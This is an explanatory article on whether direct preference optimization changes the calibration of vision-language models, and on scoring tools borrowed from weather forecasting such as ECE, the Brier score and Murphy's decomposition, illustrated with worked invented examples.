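# How Preference Optimization Changes Calibration in Vision-Language Models

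## Vision-language models, preference training and confidence

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Suppose a VLM says with 95% confidence that a photograph shows a dog. That one answer is either right or wrong, so testing the model's confidence requires collecting every answer it gave at 95% across many photographs and counting how many are right. The model is well calibrated at that level if about 95 in 100 are right, and overconfident if only 80 are.

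Developers commonly give VLMs preference training, in which the model learns from judgements that one answer is better than another. A widely used form is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. A model's confidence comes from these probabilities or from text it generates with them, so DPO may change how often answers given with 95% confidence are correct.

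### How developers build and train a VLM

A typical VLM has a visual encoder, a connection module and a large language model (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*). The encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors called visual tokens. The connection module, often a small two-layer network, maps those vectors into the space where the language model represents words. The language model then takes the visual tokens and the question together and produces an answer one token at a time, where each token is a word or part of a word. In the open model InternVL3, each image tile of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 256 visual tokens (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *InternVL3*). *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (NVIDIA, 2026) keeps the same design and adds a second encoder for sound.

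At every step, the language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Zhu and colleagues compute the training loss on text tokens only, with the visual tokens as context. A VLM trained this way learns the probability of words given a picture, but it isn't directly trained on the probability that the picture contains, for example, a dog. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the probability of the words can be used to estimate the probability that they are true of the picture.

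Training usually runs in four phases, according to the DatologyAI Team (2026), in *20/20 Vision Language Models*:

1. Pretraining joins an existing encoder and an existing language model, using large amounts of paired images and text. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, and then all three parts together on roughly two trillion more.
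2. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given good answers. The loss is the negative log-probability of each token in the good answer, given the image, the question and the tokens before it.
3. Preference training uses comparisons between answers.
4. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores answers by an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct.

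Preference training can use far less data than SFT. InternVL3 went through SFT on 21.7 million samples and preference training on about 300,000.

### Preference pairs for images

A preference pair consists of one image, one question and two answers, with a label marking the better answer. It gives the model an answer to avoid as well as one to copy, whereas SFT gives it only answers to copy. For a photograph of a dog on a sofa, the preferred answer might be "A brown dog is lying on a sofa" and the rejected one "A brown dog is lying on a sofa beside a cat". The claim about the cat is a hallucination, a statement that the image does not support. Developers of VLMs took up preference training mainly to reduce hallucination, and *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) still describes DPO as a promising approach to the problem.

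Yang and colleagues divide the methods for making preference pairs into three types. The first inserts errors into a correct description. This takes little work, but the model doesn't make these errors on its own, so training does little to suppress its real mistakes. The second has the model describe the image and a person or a stronger model correct the result. This targets real mistakes but may yield preferred answers that the model would almost never produce, and Yang and colleagues argue that DPO learns poorly from those. The third samples two answers from the model and uses a stronger model to pick the one with fewer hallucinations, though both may contain the same hallucination.

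Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) take automation further in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*. When a question has a known answer, they sample many solutions and label those that reach it preferred and the rest rejected. When it has none, they cut one of the model's own answers in half, have the model finish it without the image, and use that completion as the rejected answer. In one of their examples, the question asks where a woman in a picture is. Both answers conclude that she is in a public park, but the rejected one supports this less well with what is visible. A rejected answer is therefore not always wrong, which matters for anyone hoping that preference training will teach a model when it is right.

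Preference data does not always record a person's preference. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 580,000 preference samples, of which people annotated 30,000, or about 5%.

### From human feedback to DPO

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes in three phases. Developers begin with SFT. They then sample pairs of answers from the resulting model, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score $r$. The fit usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, under which people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. In the last phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to increase the reward minus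 a penalty. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of the SFT model.

DPO pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the best possible model under that objective is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the total rescaled to one. One can turn this around and recover the reward, up to a constant that cancels in comparisons, from how much an answer's probability has changed. Write $\rho(y)$ for the factor by which training has changed the probability of an answer $y$:

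$$\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid m, x) \,/\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m, x)$$

Putting the recovered reward into the Bradley-Terry formula then gives the DPO loss, here with the image included, as in the version that Yang and colleagues use:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\bigr)$$

- $m$ is the image and $x$ the question.
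- $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, m)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity under the reference model, normally a copy of the SFT model that stays frozen throughout.
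- $\beta$ is the constant from the penalty in RLHF. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller move away from the reference model produces the same gap in reward, so training tends to stay closer to it.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so $\rho$ equals 1 for both answers and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the probability of the sofa answer to one and a half times its reference value and halves the probability of the answer with the cat. The ratio of the first probability to the second has tripled. With $\beta = 0.1$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times \log 3 \approx 0.11$, and the loss falls to 0.64. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer kept its reference probability and the rejected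 one fell to a third of its own, or if both became less likely but $\rho$ for the preferred answer was still three times $\rho$ for the rejected one. The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, and no term in it compares a probability with how often answers at that probability are right.

Wang and colleagues found that VLMs trained with DPO alone on large preference datasets could lose the ability to give reasonable explanations and begin to repeat themselves. Their remedy is mixed preference optimization (MPO), a weighted sum of three losses:

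$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}} = a\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{preference}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{quality}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{generation}}$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the weights. The preference loss is the DPO loss. The quality loss is computed for each answer separately. It subtracts a running average of earlier rewards from the answer's implied reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and treats the result as the score of a classifier that should output 1 for preferred answers and 0 for rejected ones. The generation loss is the SFT loss on the preferred answer, averaged over its tokens. It directly rewards a higher probability for that answer, regardless of the rejected answer's probability. MPO follows SFT in both InternVL3 and Keye-VL, so a VLM "after preference training" has often also had more training on the SFT loss.

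### Three kinds of confidence

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its answer being right. Researchers obtain it from VLMs in three main ways, which can give different results.

Token confidence comes from the probabilities the model gives to its output tokens. For multiple-choice questions, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, take the log-probability $z_k$ of each option's label and rescale so that the options sum to one:

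$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest $p_k$ is the model's confidence in its choice. Stated confidence, which papers usually call verbalized confidence, is the figure the model writes when prompted for one, such as "95%". The stated figures for the different options need not add up to 100%. Sampled confidence is the share of repeated answers to the same question that agree. Measuring it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but it takes many runs instead of one.

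These measures of confidence can differ when the model reasons before it answers. In one run on the photograph of the dog, the text might mention floppy ears and a collar and conclude "dog", with a probability of 0.95 for that last token. This token confidence is conditional on the reasoning already written. If three of ten runs instead begin with the snow and the grey coat and conclude "wolf", each with a high token probability, sampled confidence in "dog" is 70%. When prompted for a percentage, the model might answer "90%".

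For a one-token answer with no reasoning, sampled confidence approaches token confidence as the number of samples grows, provided the answers are sampled from the model's own probabilities. The two measures can also differ when the same answer can be worded in different ways. If a model gives 0.60 to "dog" and 0.35 to "puppy", its token confidence is 60% for the word "dog" but 95% for the animal, because both words count.

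### Calibration, overconfidence and expected calibration error

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as perfect when, for every value $p$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence. Of 100 answers at 0.8, about 80 should be right. A model is overconfident where its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident where it falls short, and the same model can be both at different levels.

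The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is an invented example, with 100 answers to the question of which animal a photograph shows:

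| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.10. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is overconfident by 15 points. Over all 100 answers, the average confidence is 0.69 and the accuracy is 0.61. The difference is only 0.08 because the model is slightly underconfident in the bottom bin, which partly offsets the others. ECE prevents this cancellation between bins by taking absolute values, but errors within a bin can still cancel, and the result depends on the number of bins.

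ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so if it rises after DPO, only the bins or the averages show which the model has become. A low ECE is not enough to make confidence useful. A model that assigned a confidence of 0.61 to all 100 of these answers would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores would not help identify the 39 wrong ones.

### What "better calibrated after DPO" could mean

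A definite comparison of calibration before and after preference training requires specifying the event, the kind of confidence and the earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model).

The event is whatever the confidence refers to. It could be that the chosen option is correct, that a particular object is in the picture, or that a whole description contains no false statement. These have very different probabilities. If a description mentions ten objects and each mention is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole description is right only about 60% of the time. In the DPO loss, $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the probability of yet another event, that the labeller prefers one answer to the other. A model could therefore predict preferences perfectly and still be badly calibrated about whether an object is in the picture.

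The same model can appear well or poorly calibrated depending on which kind of confidence is measured. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMBench, a general multiple-choice benchmark, Dang and colleagues report an ECE of 0.044 for token confidence and 0.376 for stated confidence. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because they record stated confidence as 50% whenever the model omits the number or ignores the template. Still, comparing token confidence before training with stated confidence afterwards could suggest a large effect of DPO where there was none.

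Choosing a checkpoint for comparison is difficult because developers order the training stages differently. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, apply SFT, then MPO, then reinforcement learning on freshly sampled answers. *MindGPT-4ov* (2025) instead applies reinforcement learning before finishing with DPO. In both cases, comparing the SFT model with the final model would mix the effects of reinforcement learning with those of MPO or DPO. Yang and colleagues fine-tune their model on corrected answers before running DPO and use that fine-tuned version as the reference model, so a comparison with the original model would include the effects of SFT as well as DPO. The cleanest baseline for DPO is the checkpoint from which it starts. Because MPO includes an SFT loss, it helps to have a second baseline trained with SFT on the preferred answers alone. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained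 such a model to compare accuracy, and the same design would also work for calibration.

Preference optimization can reduce a VLM's hallucinations while making its calibration worse. A hallucination rate counts false statements, while calibration compares that count with the number of false statements the model's confidence implies. For example, a VLM might make 100 statements about objects at an average confidence of 0.80, of which 80 are true. After DPO, it makes 100 statements at an average confidence of 0.99, of which 90 are true. Hallucinations have halved from 20 to 10, but average confidence, which used to match accuracy, now exceeds it by nine percentage points, and most of the ten remaining errors have confidence close to 1. Calibration can also improve without a fall in hallucinations, if confidence drops to match an unchanged error rate.

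Public results on preference training in vision-language models mostly cover benchmark scores rather than confidence. InternVL 2.5 (2024) comes in seven sizes, each with and without Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), with published scores on eight benchmarks. On HallusionBench, which tests for hallucination, the MPO version did better at six of the seven sizes. The published scores include no confidence values, but both versions of each model are public, so anyone with the hardware to run them could measure calibration before and after MPO.

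## How meteorologists score probability forecasts

Meteorologists score forecasts such as "70% chance of rain" on whether the probabilities match observed frequencies (calibration) and whether they are higher on wet days than on dry ones. They measure both because a forecaster who announces 30% every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Both measurements also apply to a VLM. The event is a correct answer, the forecast is the model's confidence, and the base rate (how often the event happens overall) is the model's accuracy.

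### The Brier score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop weather forecasters from playing the scoring system. Forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather, so they hedged and forecast something other than what they expected. Brier proposed averaging the squared difference between each probability and what happened. For $n$ answers with confidence $p_i$ and outcome $y_i$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the modern form is

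$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A model that is certain and right every time scores 0, one that is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score for a yes-or-no event. Papers on classifiers with many classes often still use the sum, so it is worth checking which version a published figure uses.

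Brier's first example has ten daily forecasts, and it rained on three of the days. On the modern scale, the forecasts score 0.095. A forecaster who can't tell the days apart does best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.21. In practice, nobody knows the 30% in advance, and a forecaster who used a rate of 20% from past records would score 0.22.

### Why honest confidence scores best

Suppose an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model reports $p$. The expected score is

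$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The report affects only $(p-q)^2$, which is smallest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) points out that the error rate is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on which side of one half the forecast falls, so reports of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score.

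Some natural-looking scores are not proper, such as the average absolute difference between confidence and outcome. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, reporting 0.8 gives an expected error of 0.32, while reporting 1 gives 0.20, so this score rewards overconfidence. Under the Brier score, where lower is also better, the same two reports get 0.16 and 0.20, so reporting the true probability gives the better expected score.

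A model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is p(1 − p), where p is that accuracy.

### Splitting the score into three terms

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, separated the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty terms. To derive these terms, we group the answers by confidence. Group $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ answers, all with confidence $p_k$, and a fraction $a_k$ of them are right. The group's share of the answers is $w_k = n_k/n$, and the overall accuracy is $\bar a$.

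Within a group, a fraction $a_k$ of the answers have squared error $(1-p_k)^2$ and the others have $p_k^2$. By the same algebra as for honest reporting, their average is $(p_k - a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$. Averaging over the groups gives

$$\mathrm{BS} = \sum_k w_k (p_k - a_k)^2 + \sum_k w_k\, a_k(1-a_k)$$

The second sum is the error that would remain if the model reported each group's true accuracy. Because the average of $a_k^2$ exceeds $\bar a^2$ by exactly the variance of the $a_k$, that sum equals $\bar a(1-\bar a)$ minus the variance. The result is

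$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability term}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty term}}$$

The reliability term measures miscalibration, so despite its name a smaller value is better. It resembles ECE with squares in place of absolute values. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers given at different confidence levels, and a larger value is better. The uncertainty term depends only on accuracy and peaks at 0.25 when half the answers are right.

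Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains the terms without algebra by comparing three scores. The first uses the reported confidences, the second replaces each confidence with the true accuracy of its group, and the third uses the overall accuracy as a constant forecast. Reliability is how much the second score improves on the first, resolution is how much the second improves on the third, and uncertainty is the third score itself. The same method works for other scores, and Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score can be decomposed this way.

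### Three models with the same accuracy

Three imaginary models give the same 1,000 answers and differ only in the confidence they report. In an easy group of 600 answers, 95% are right, and in a hard group of 400, 60% are right. Each model therefore has 570 + 240 = 810 right answers, an accuracy of 0.81.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, easy group | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
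| Confidence, hard group | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average confidence | 0.810 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.152 | 0.160 |
| Reliability term | 0 | 0.042 | 0.026 |
| Resolution | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Brier score | 0.125 | 0.166 | 0.180 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The uncertainty term is $0.81 \times 0.19 = 0.154$ for all three. For A and B, resolution is

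$$0.6\,(0.95-0.81)^2 + 0.4\,(0.60-0.81)^2 = 0.029$$

Model C gives every answer the same confidence, so all its answers fall into one group. That group's accuracy is the overall accuracy, so the model's resolution is zero. Model B is overconfident by 0.04 in the easy group and by 0.32 in the hard one. Its ECE is $0.6 \times 0.04 + 0.4 \times 0.32 = 0.152$ and its reliability term is $0.6 \times 0.04^2 + 0.4 \times 0.32^2 = 0.042$. Its Brier score is $0.042 - 0.029 + 0.154$, which is 0.166 when calculated from the unrounded terms.

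AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. There are $810 \times 190 = 153{,}900$ pairs of a right and a wrong answer. For A and B, the right answer comes from the easy group and the wrong one from the hard group in $570 \times 160 = 91{,}200$ pairs, so the right answer has higher confidence. Another 55,500 pairs are ties because both answers come from the same group. The AUROC is therefore $(91{,}200 + 55{,}500/2)/153{,}900 \approx 0.77$. For C, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

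B and C look about equally bad by ECE. But checking the 400 answers to which B gave the lower confidence would catch 160 of the 190 errors. C gives every answer the same confidence, so it can't be used to choose which answers to check, and 400 picked at random would contain about 76 errors. B is also easy to repair. Replacing 0.99 with 0.95 and 0.92 with 0.60 turns B into A, with a Brier score of 0.125. The best replacement for C's 0.97 is 0.81, which brings its ECE to zero and its Brier score to 0.154 but still gives every answer the same confidence.

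C scores better than B on the reliability term, the reverse of their order under ECE, because squaring gives extra weight to B's 32-point gap in the hard group. Neither measure of miscalibration reflects how B's confidence separates easy answers from hard ones.

### Reliability diagrams and sharpness

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point for each confidence value or bin. Points on the diagonal are calibrated, and points below it are overconfident. Model A's points lie on the diagonal at 0.60 and 0.95. Model B's points have the same accuracies but lie further right, at confidences of 0.92 and 0.99. Model C has a single point, at a confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.81. The reliability term is the average squared vertical distance from the diagonal, and resolution is the average squared vertical distance from a horizontal line at the overall accuracy.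 Both averages weight each point by its number of answers.

The points themselves don't show those numbers, so most diagrams include a histogram of the confidence values. Brier warned that even when forecast and observed frequencies match well, one can't tell how useful the forecasts are without knowing how often the forecaster used each probability. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* describes both kinds of plot for seasonal forecasts, such as the chance that spring temperatures in Europe will fall in the upper third of their range.

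Sharpness is how far confidence values spread around their average, regardless of whether the answers are correct. Measured as a variance, it is 0.0294 for A, 0.0012 for B and zero for C. B has the same resolution as A but about a twenty-fifth of the sharpness. Sharpness and resolution are equal in a perfectly calibrated model, because each confidence value matches the accuracy of the answers given that confidence. A badly calibrated model can be quite sharp and have no resolution, for example if it tosses a coin to choose a confidence of either 0.5 or 0.99.

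The literature uses the word inconsistently. Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, uses it for the variance of the forecasts, while Bröcker mentions it as another name for resolution. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, uses it for the uncertainty term minus resolution, a quantity that gets smaller as forecasts improve.

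Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, showed how these tools fit together. Apart from their order in time, everything about a set of forecasts is in the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which gives how often each confidence occurs with a right answer and how often with a wrong one. They factored that distribution in two ways. The first combines the accuracy at each confidence with the frequency of each confidence, which a reliability diagram and its histogram show. The second combines the overall accuracy with the distributions of confidence among right answers and among wrong answers. For model B, 70% of right answers have a confidence of 0.99, compared with 16% of wrong ones. AUROC is calculated by comparing those two distributions, so it can stay high when calibration is poor.

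### Skill against the base rate

A Brier score of 0.166 means little by itself. The Brier skill score compares it with the score for always reporting the base rate, which is the uncertainty term:

$$\mathrm{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{BS}}{\bar a(1-\bar a)} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability term}}{\text{uncertainty term}}$$

A perfect model has a skill of 1, and one that always forecasts the base rate has a skill of 0. Model A's skill is 0.19, B's is −0.08 and C's is −0.17. B thus does worse than a constant forecast of 0.81, because its miscalibration lowers its skill more than its resolution raises it.

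Forecasts with the same Brier score can differ greatly in skill when the base rates differ, as Foulley's football forecasts show. They give probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win for 384 group-stage matches of the UEFA Champions League over four seasons. The Brier score is 0.1849 for both home wins and draws. But home wins happened in 43% of the matches and draws in 25%, so always forecasting those frequencies would have scored 0.246 for home wins and 0.188 for draws. The skill, or proportional improvement over that constant forecast, is about 25% for home wins and 1.4% for draws.

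The overall base rate can also be too easy to beat. Siegert argues that the reference should be whatever forecast people would use if they had no other. In an example on European summer temperatures, scored with a relative of the Brier score for continuous quantities, resolution falls by 45% when the reference is a forecast based on the previous summer instead of the long-run distribution. A VLM's resolution can fall in the same way. Suppose the 600 easy answers in the three-model example are all about colours and the 400 hard ones are all about counting. A user who already knows the accuracy for each type of question learns nothing more from model A's confidence, so A's resolution against that reference is zero.

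### What recalibration can and cannot change

Recalibration replaces each reported confidence $p$ with $f(p)$, where $f$ is a function fitted on labelled examples. If $f$ is strictly increasing, recalibration cannot change AUROC. AUROC depends only on how the two confidences compare in each pair of a right and a wrong answer, and a strictly increasing $f$ preserves both their order and any ties.

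Recalibrating with a strictly increasing function cannot change resolution either. Such a function never gives two different confidence values the same new value, so the groups contain the same answers as before, with the same accuracies $a_k$ and shares $w_k$, and resolution depends only on these quantities. In the reliability diagram, recalibration moves points horizontally onto the diagonal without changing their heights.

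A function that gives two groups the same new value merges them, and resolution falls by

$$\frac{w_1 w_2}{w_1 + w_2}(a_1 - a_2)^2$$

Merging the two groups of model B would reduce its resolution by $0.24 \times 0.35^2 = 0.029$, to zero. Bröcker proved that no function of a forecast can have more resolution than the forecast itself, for any strictly proper score. For weather services, Zhu and Ebert write, this means that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution.

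The proof applies to corrections that use only the reported confidence. A method that also uses the probabilities of the other options, or the image, adds new information and can raise resolution. Resolution also does not depend on whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. If a model gave 0.60 to the easy group and 0.95 to the hard one, its resolution would still be 0.029, though its AUROC would be 0.23. Recalibration would have to reverse the ranking to use that information.

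Weather forecasting has a real counterpart to model B. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined one-day-ahead forecasts of rain at Niamey, in Niger, from July to September 2016. Forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs a leading global system of 52 parallel simulations, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate. Miscalibration accounted for 0.066 of that score. Without it, the score would have been 0.200, better than the 0.206 that the best of the three competing forecasts, a purely statistical method, received as issued. The same correction would have improved the statistical method's score to 0.189, but the Centre's forecasts, despite having the worst score of the four, still contained more usable information than the other two.

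These corrected scores are somewhat better than they should be, because Dimitriadis and colleagues fitted and scored the correction on the same set of fewer than 100 days. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that such calculations overstate what recalibration could achieve. A fair test requires fitting the function on one set of answers and scoring it on another.

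### What a paper's partial figures allow

Papers on VLMs often publish accuracy and ECE and nothing else about confidence. Some of the missing quantities can still be bounded. Let $g_m$ be average confidence minus accuracy in bin $m$, and $w_m$ the bin's share of the answers. Then ECE is the weighted average of $|g_m|$, and the reliability term for the same bins is the weighted average of $g_m^2$. The average of a square is never below the square of the average, and no $|g_m|$ exceeds the largest gap $g_{\max}$, so

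$$\mathrm{ECE}^2 \;\le\; \text{reliability term} \;\le\; \mathrm{ECE} \times g_{\max}$$

For model B, the limits are 0.023 and 0.049, and the true value is 0.042. Model C has the same gap everywhere, so both limits equal 0.026. If a paper does not report the largest gap, the only safe value for $g_{\max}$ is 1, which makes the upper limit equal to ECE.

Average confidence minus accuracy is the weighted average of the $g_m$ with their signs. Positive and negative gaps can cancel in it, so its size cannot exceed ECE:

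$$\bigl|\,\overline{\mathrm{conf}} - \bar a\,\bigr| \;\le\; \mathrm{ECE}$$

The sign of the gap between average confidence and accuracy (confidence minus accuracy) shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on average, which expected calibration error (ECE) does not show. For a model that is overconfident on average, half the sum of ECE and the gap is the part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins, and half their difference is the part from underconfident bins. With an accuracy of 0.70, an average confidence of 0.78 and an ECE of 0.10, the gap is 0.08, so overconfident bins contribute 0.09 and underconfident bins 0.01. If the gap equals ECE, no bin is underconfident.

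If a paper reports average confidence and accuracy but no ECE, the gap between them is still a lower bound on ECE. The square of that gap is a lower bound on the Brier score. Yates's decomposition of the Brier score, which Hebling Vieira rearranges, includes the squared gap as a separate term called "calibration in the large".

None of these figures says anything about resolution. Models B and C have the same accuracy and nearly the same average confidence and ECE, yet B has resolution and C has none. An AUROC above 0.5 does show that there is some, because if accuracy were equal at every confidence, right and wrong answers would have identical distributions of confidence. But it does not fix the amount. For that one needs a table of the bins or a Brier score. With a Brier score,

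$$\text{resolution} = \text{reliability term} + \bar a(1-\bar a) - \mathrm{BS}$$

and the limits on the reliability term become limits on resolution. For B they are 0.011 and 0.036, around a true value of 0.029. For C both are zero. So four published figures (accuracy, ECE, the largest gap and the Brier score) would be enough to tell the two models apart.

### How bins distort the terms

The decomposition is exact when the model uses a small set of confidence values. Token confidence can take almost any value, so researchers sort it into bins and treat each bin as a group. Machine learning researchers most often use equal-width bins. With ten bins, B's values of 0.92 and 0.99 are both in the top one. B's ECE remains 0.152 because both gaps have the same sign, but its resolution falls to zero and its reliability term drops from 0.042 to 0.023. On a reliability diagram, B would look almost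 the same as C. With fifteen bins, the top one starts at 0.933, so the two values separate again. The choice of bins therefore matters in any comparison where training pushes most of a model's confidence above 0.9. Bins with equal numbers of answers are less likely to merge different confidence values.

With ten bins, B's three terms add up to 0.177, but its Brier score is 0.166. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, traces such mismatches to how much forecasts vary inside each bin and how closely that variation follows the outcomes. In 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal, the three terms added up to as much as 25% more than the true score when there were few bins. The paper recommends counting the two extra terms as part of resolution, which for B recovers 0.011 of the lost 0.029.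 The terms in Siegert's method of subtracting scores add up exactly, but the method puts the mismatch into the reliability term instead.

Splitting a bin in two can raise ECE and the reliability term but never lower them, because gaps of opposite sign no longer cancel. An ECE from 20 bins is therefore not comparable with one from 10. For the same home-win forecasts, Foulley computed a reliability term of 0.0035 with equal-width bins, 0.0030 with equal-count bins and 0.0116 with bins chosen by an algorithm. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that the reliability diagram for one set of Niamey forecasts changes drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins.

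### Small samples and consistency bars

Even a perfectly calibrated model will show gaps between confidence and accuracy in a finite sample. If a bin holds 100 answers with confidence 0.80 and a true accuracy of 0.80, the observed accuracy will typically be about 0.03 too high or too low. ECE averages the absolute values of these gaps, so they don't cancel, and an ECE of 0.03 on a benchmark of 1,000 questions may be entirely noise. Using more bins increases the noise because each bin holds fewer answers.

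The reliability term has the same upward bias, and so does resolution, because chance differences between bins look like real ones. Siegert (2014), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested a correction by Ferro and Fricker on simulated forecasts for which the true terms were known. For the reliability term it subtracts

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n_k-1}\,a_k(1-a_k)$$

In 100 simulated samples of 250 forecasts each, the uncorrected reliability term was on average 0.0032 above the true value of 0.034, and the corrected term was on average 0.0012 below it. The correction would be 0.0003 for model B's 1,000 answers and 0.003 for 100 answers. A study that tests a model on the same questions before and after training is partly protected because the two measurements share some of the bias, but the bias can still differ if the confidence values have moved into different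 bins.

*Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) introduced consistency bars, which show how much scatter to expect from a calibrated model. To compute them, one assumes that the model is calibrated, draws random outcomes with the probabilities it reported, recomputes the accuracy in each bin, and repeats this many times. Each bar covers the range containing, say, 90% of the simulated accuracies. For 100 answers at 0.80, the bar runs from about 0.73 to 0.86, and for 20 answers, from about 0.65 to 0.95. A point outside its bar is evidence of miscalibration, though with ten bins, about one point would fall outside by chance even if the model is calibrated.

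The bars assume that the answers are independent. VLM benchmarks often include several questions about the same image, and a model that misreads the image may get all of them wrong. The true scatter is then wider than the bars. One way to allow for this is to resample whole images instead of single questions.

### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues use a method they call CORP to avoid having to choose bins. They assume only that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises, and fit the best curve with that property, which is called isotonic regression. The algorithm first sorts the answers by confidence and treats each as its own block, with an accuracy of 0 or 1. Wherever a block has a lower accuracy than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and averages them, repeating this until no drops remain.

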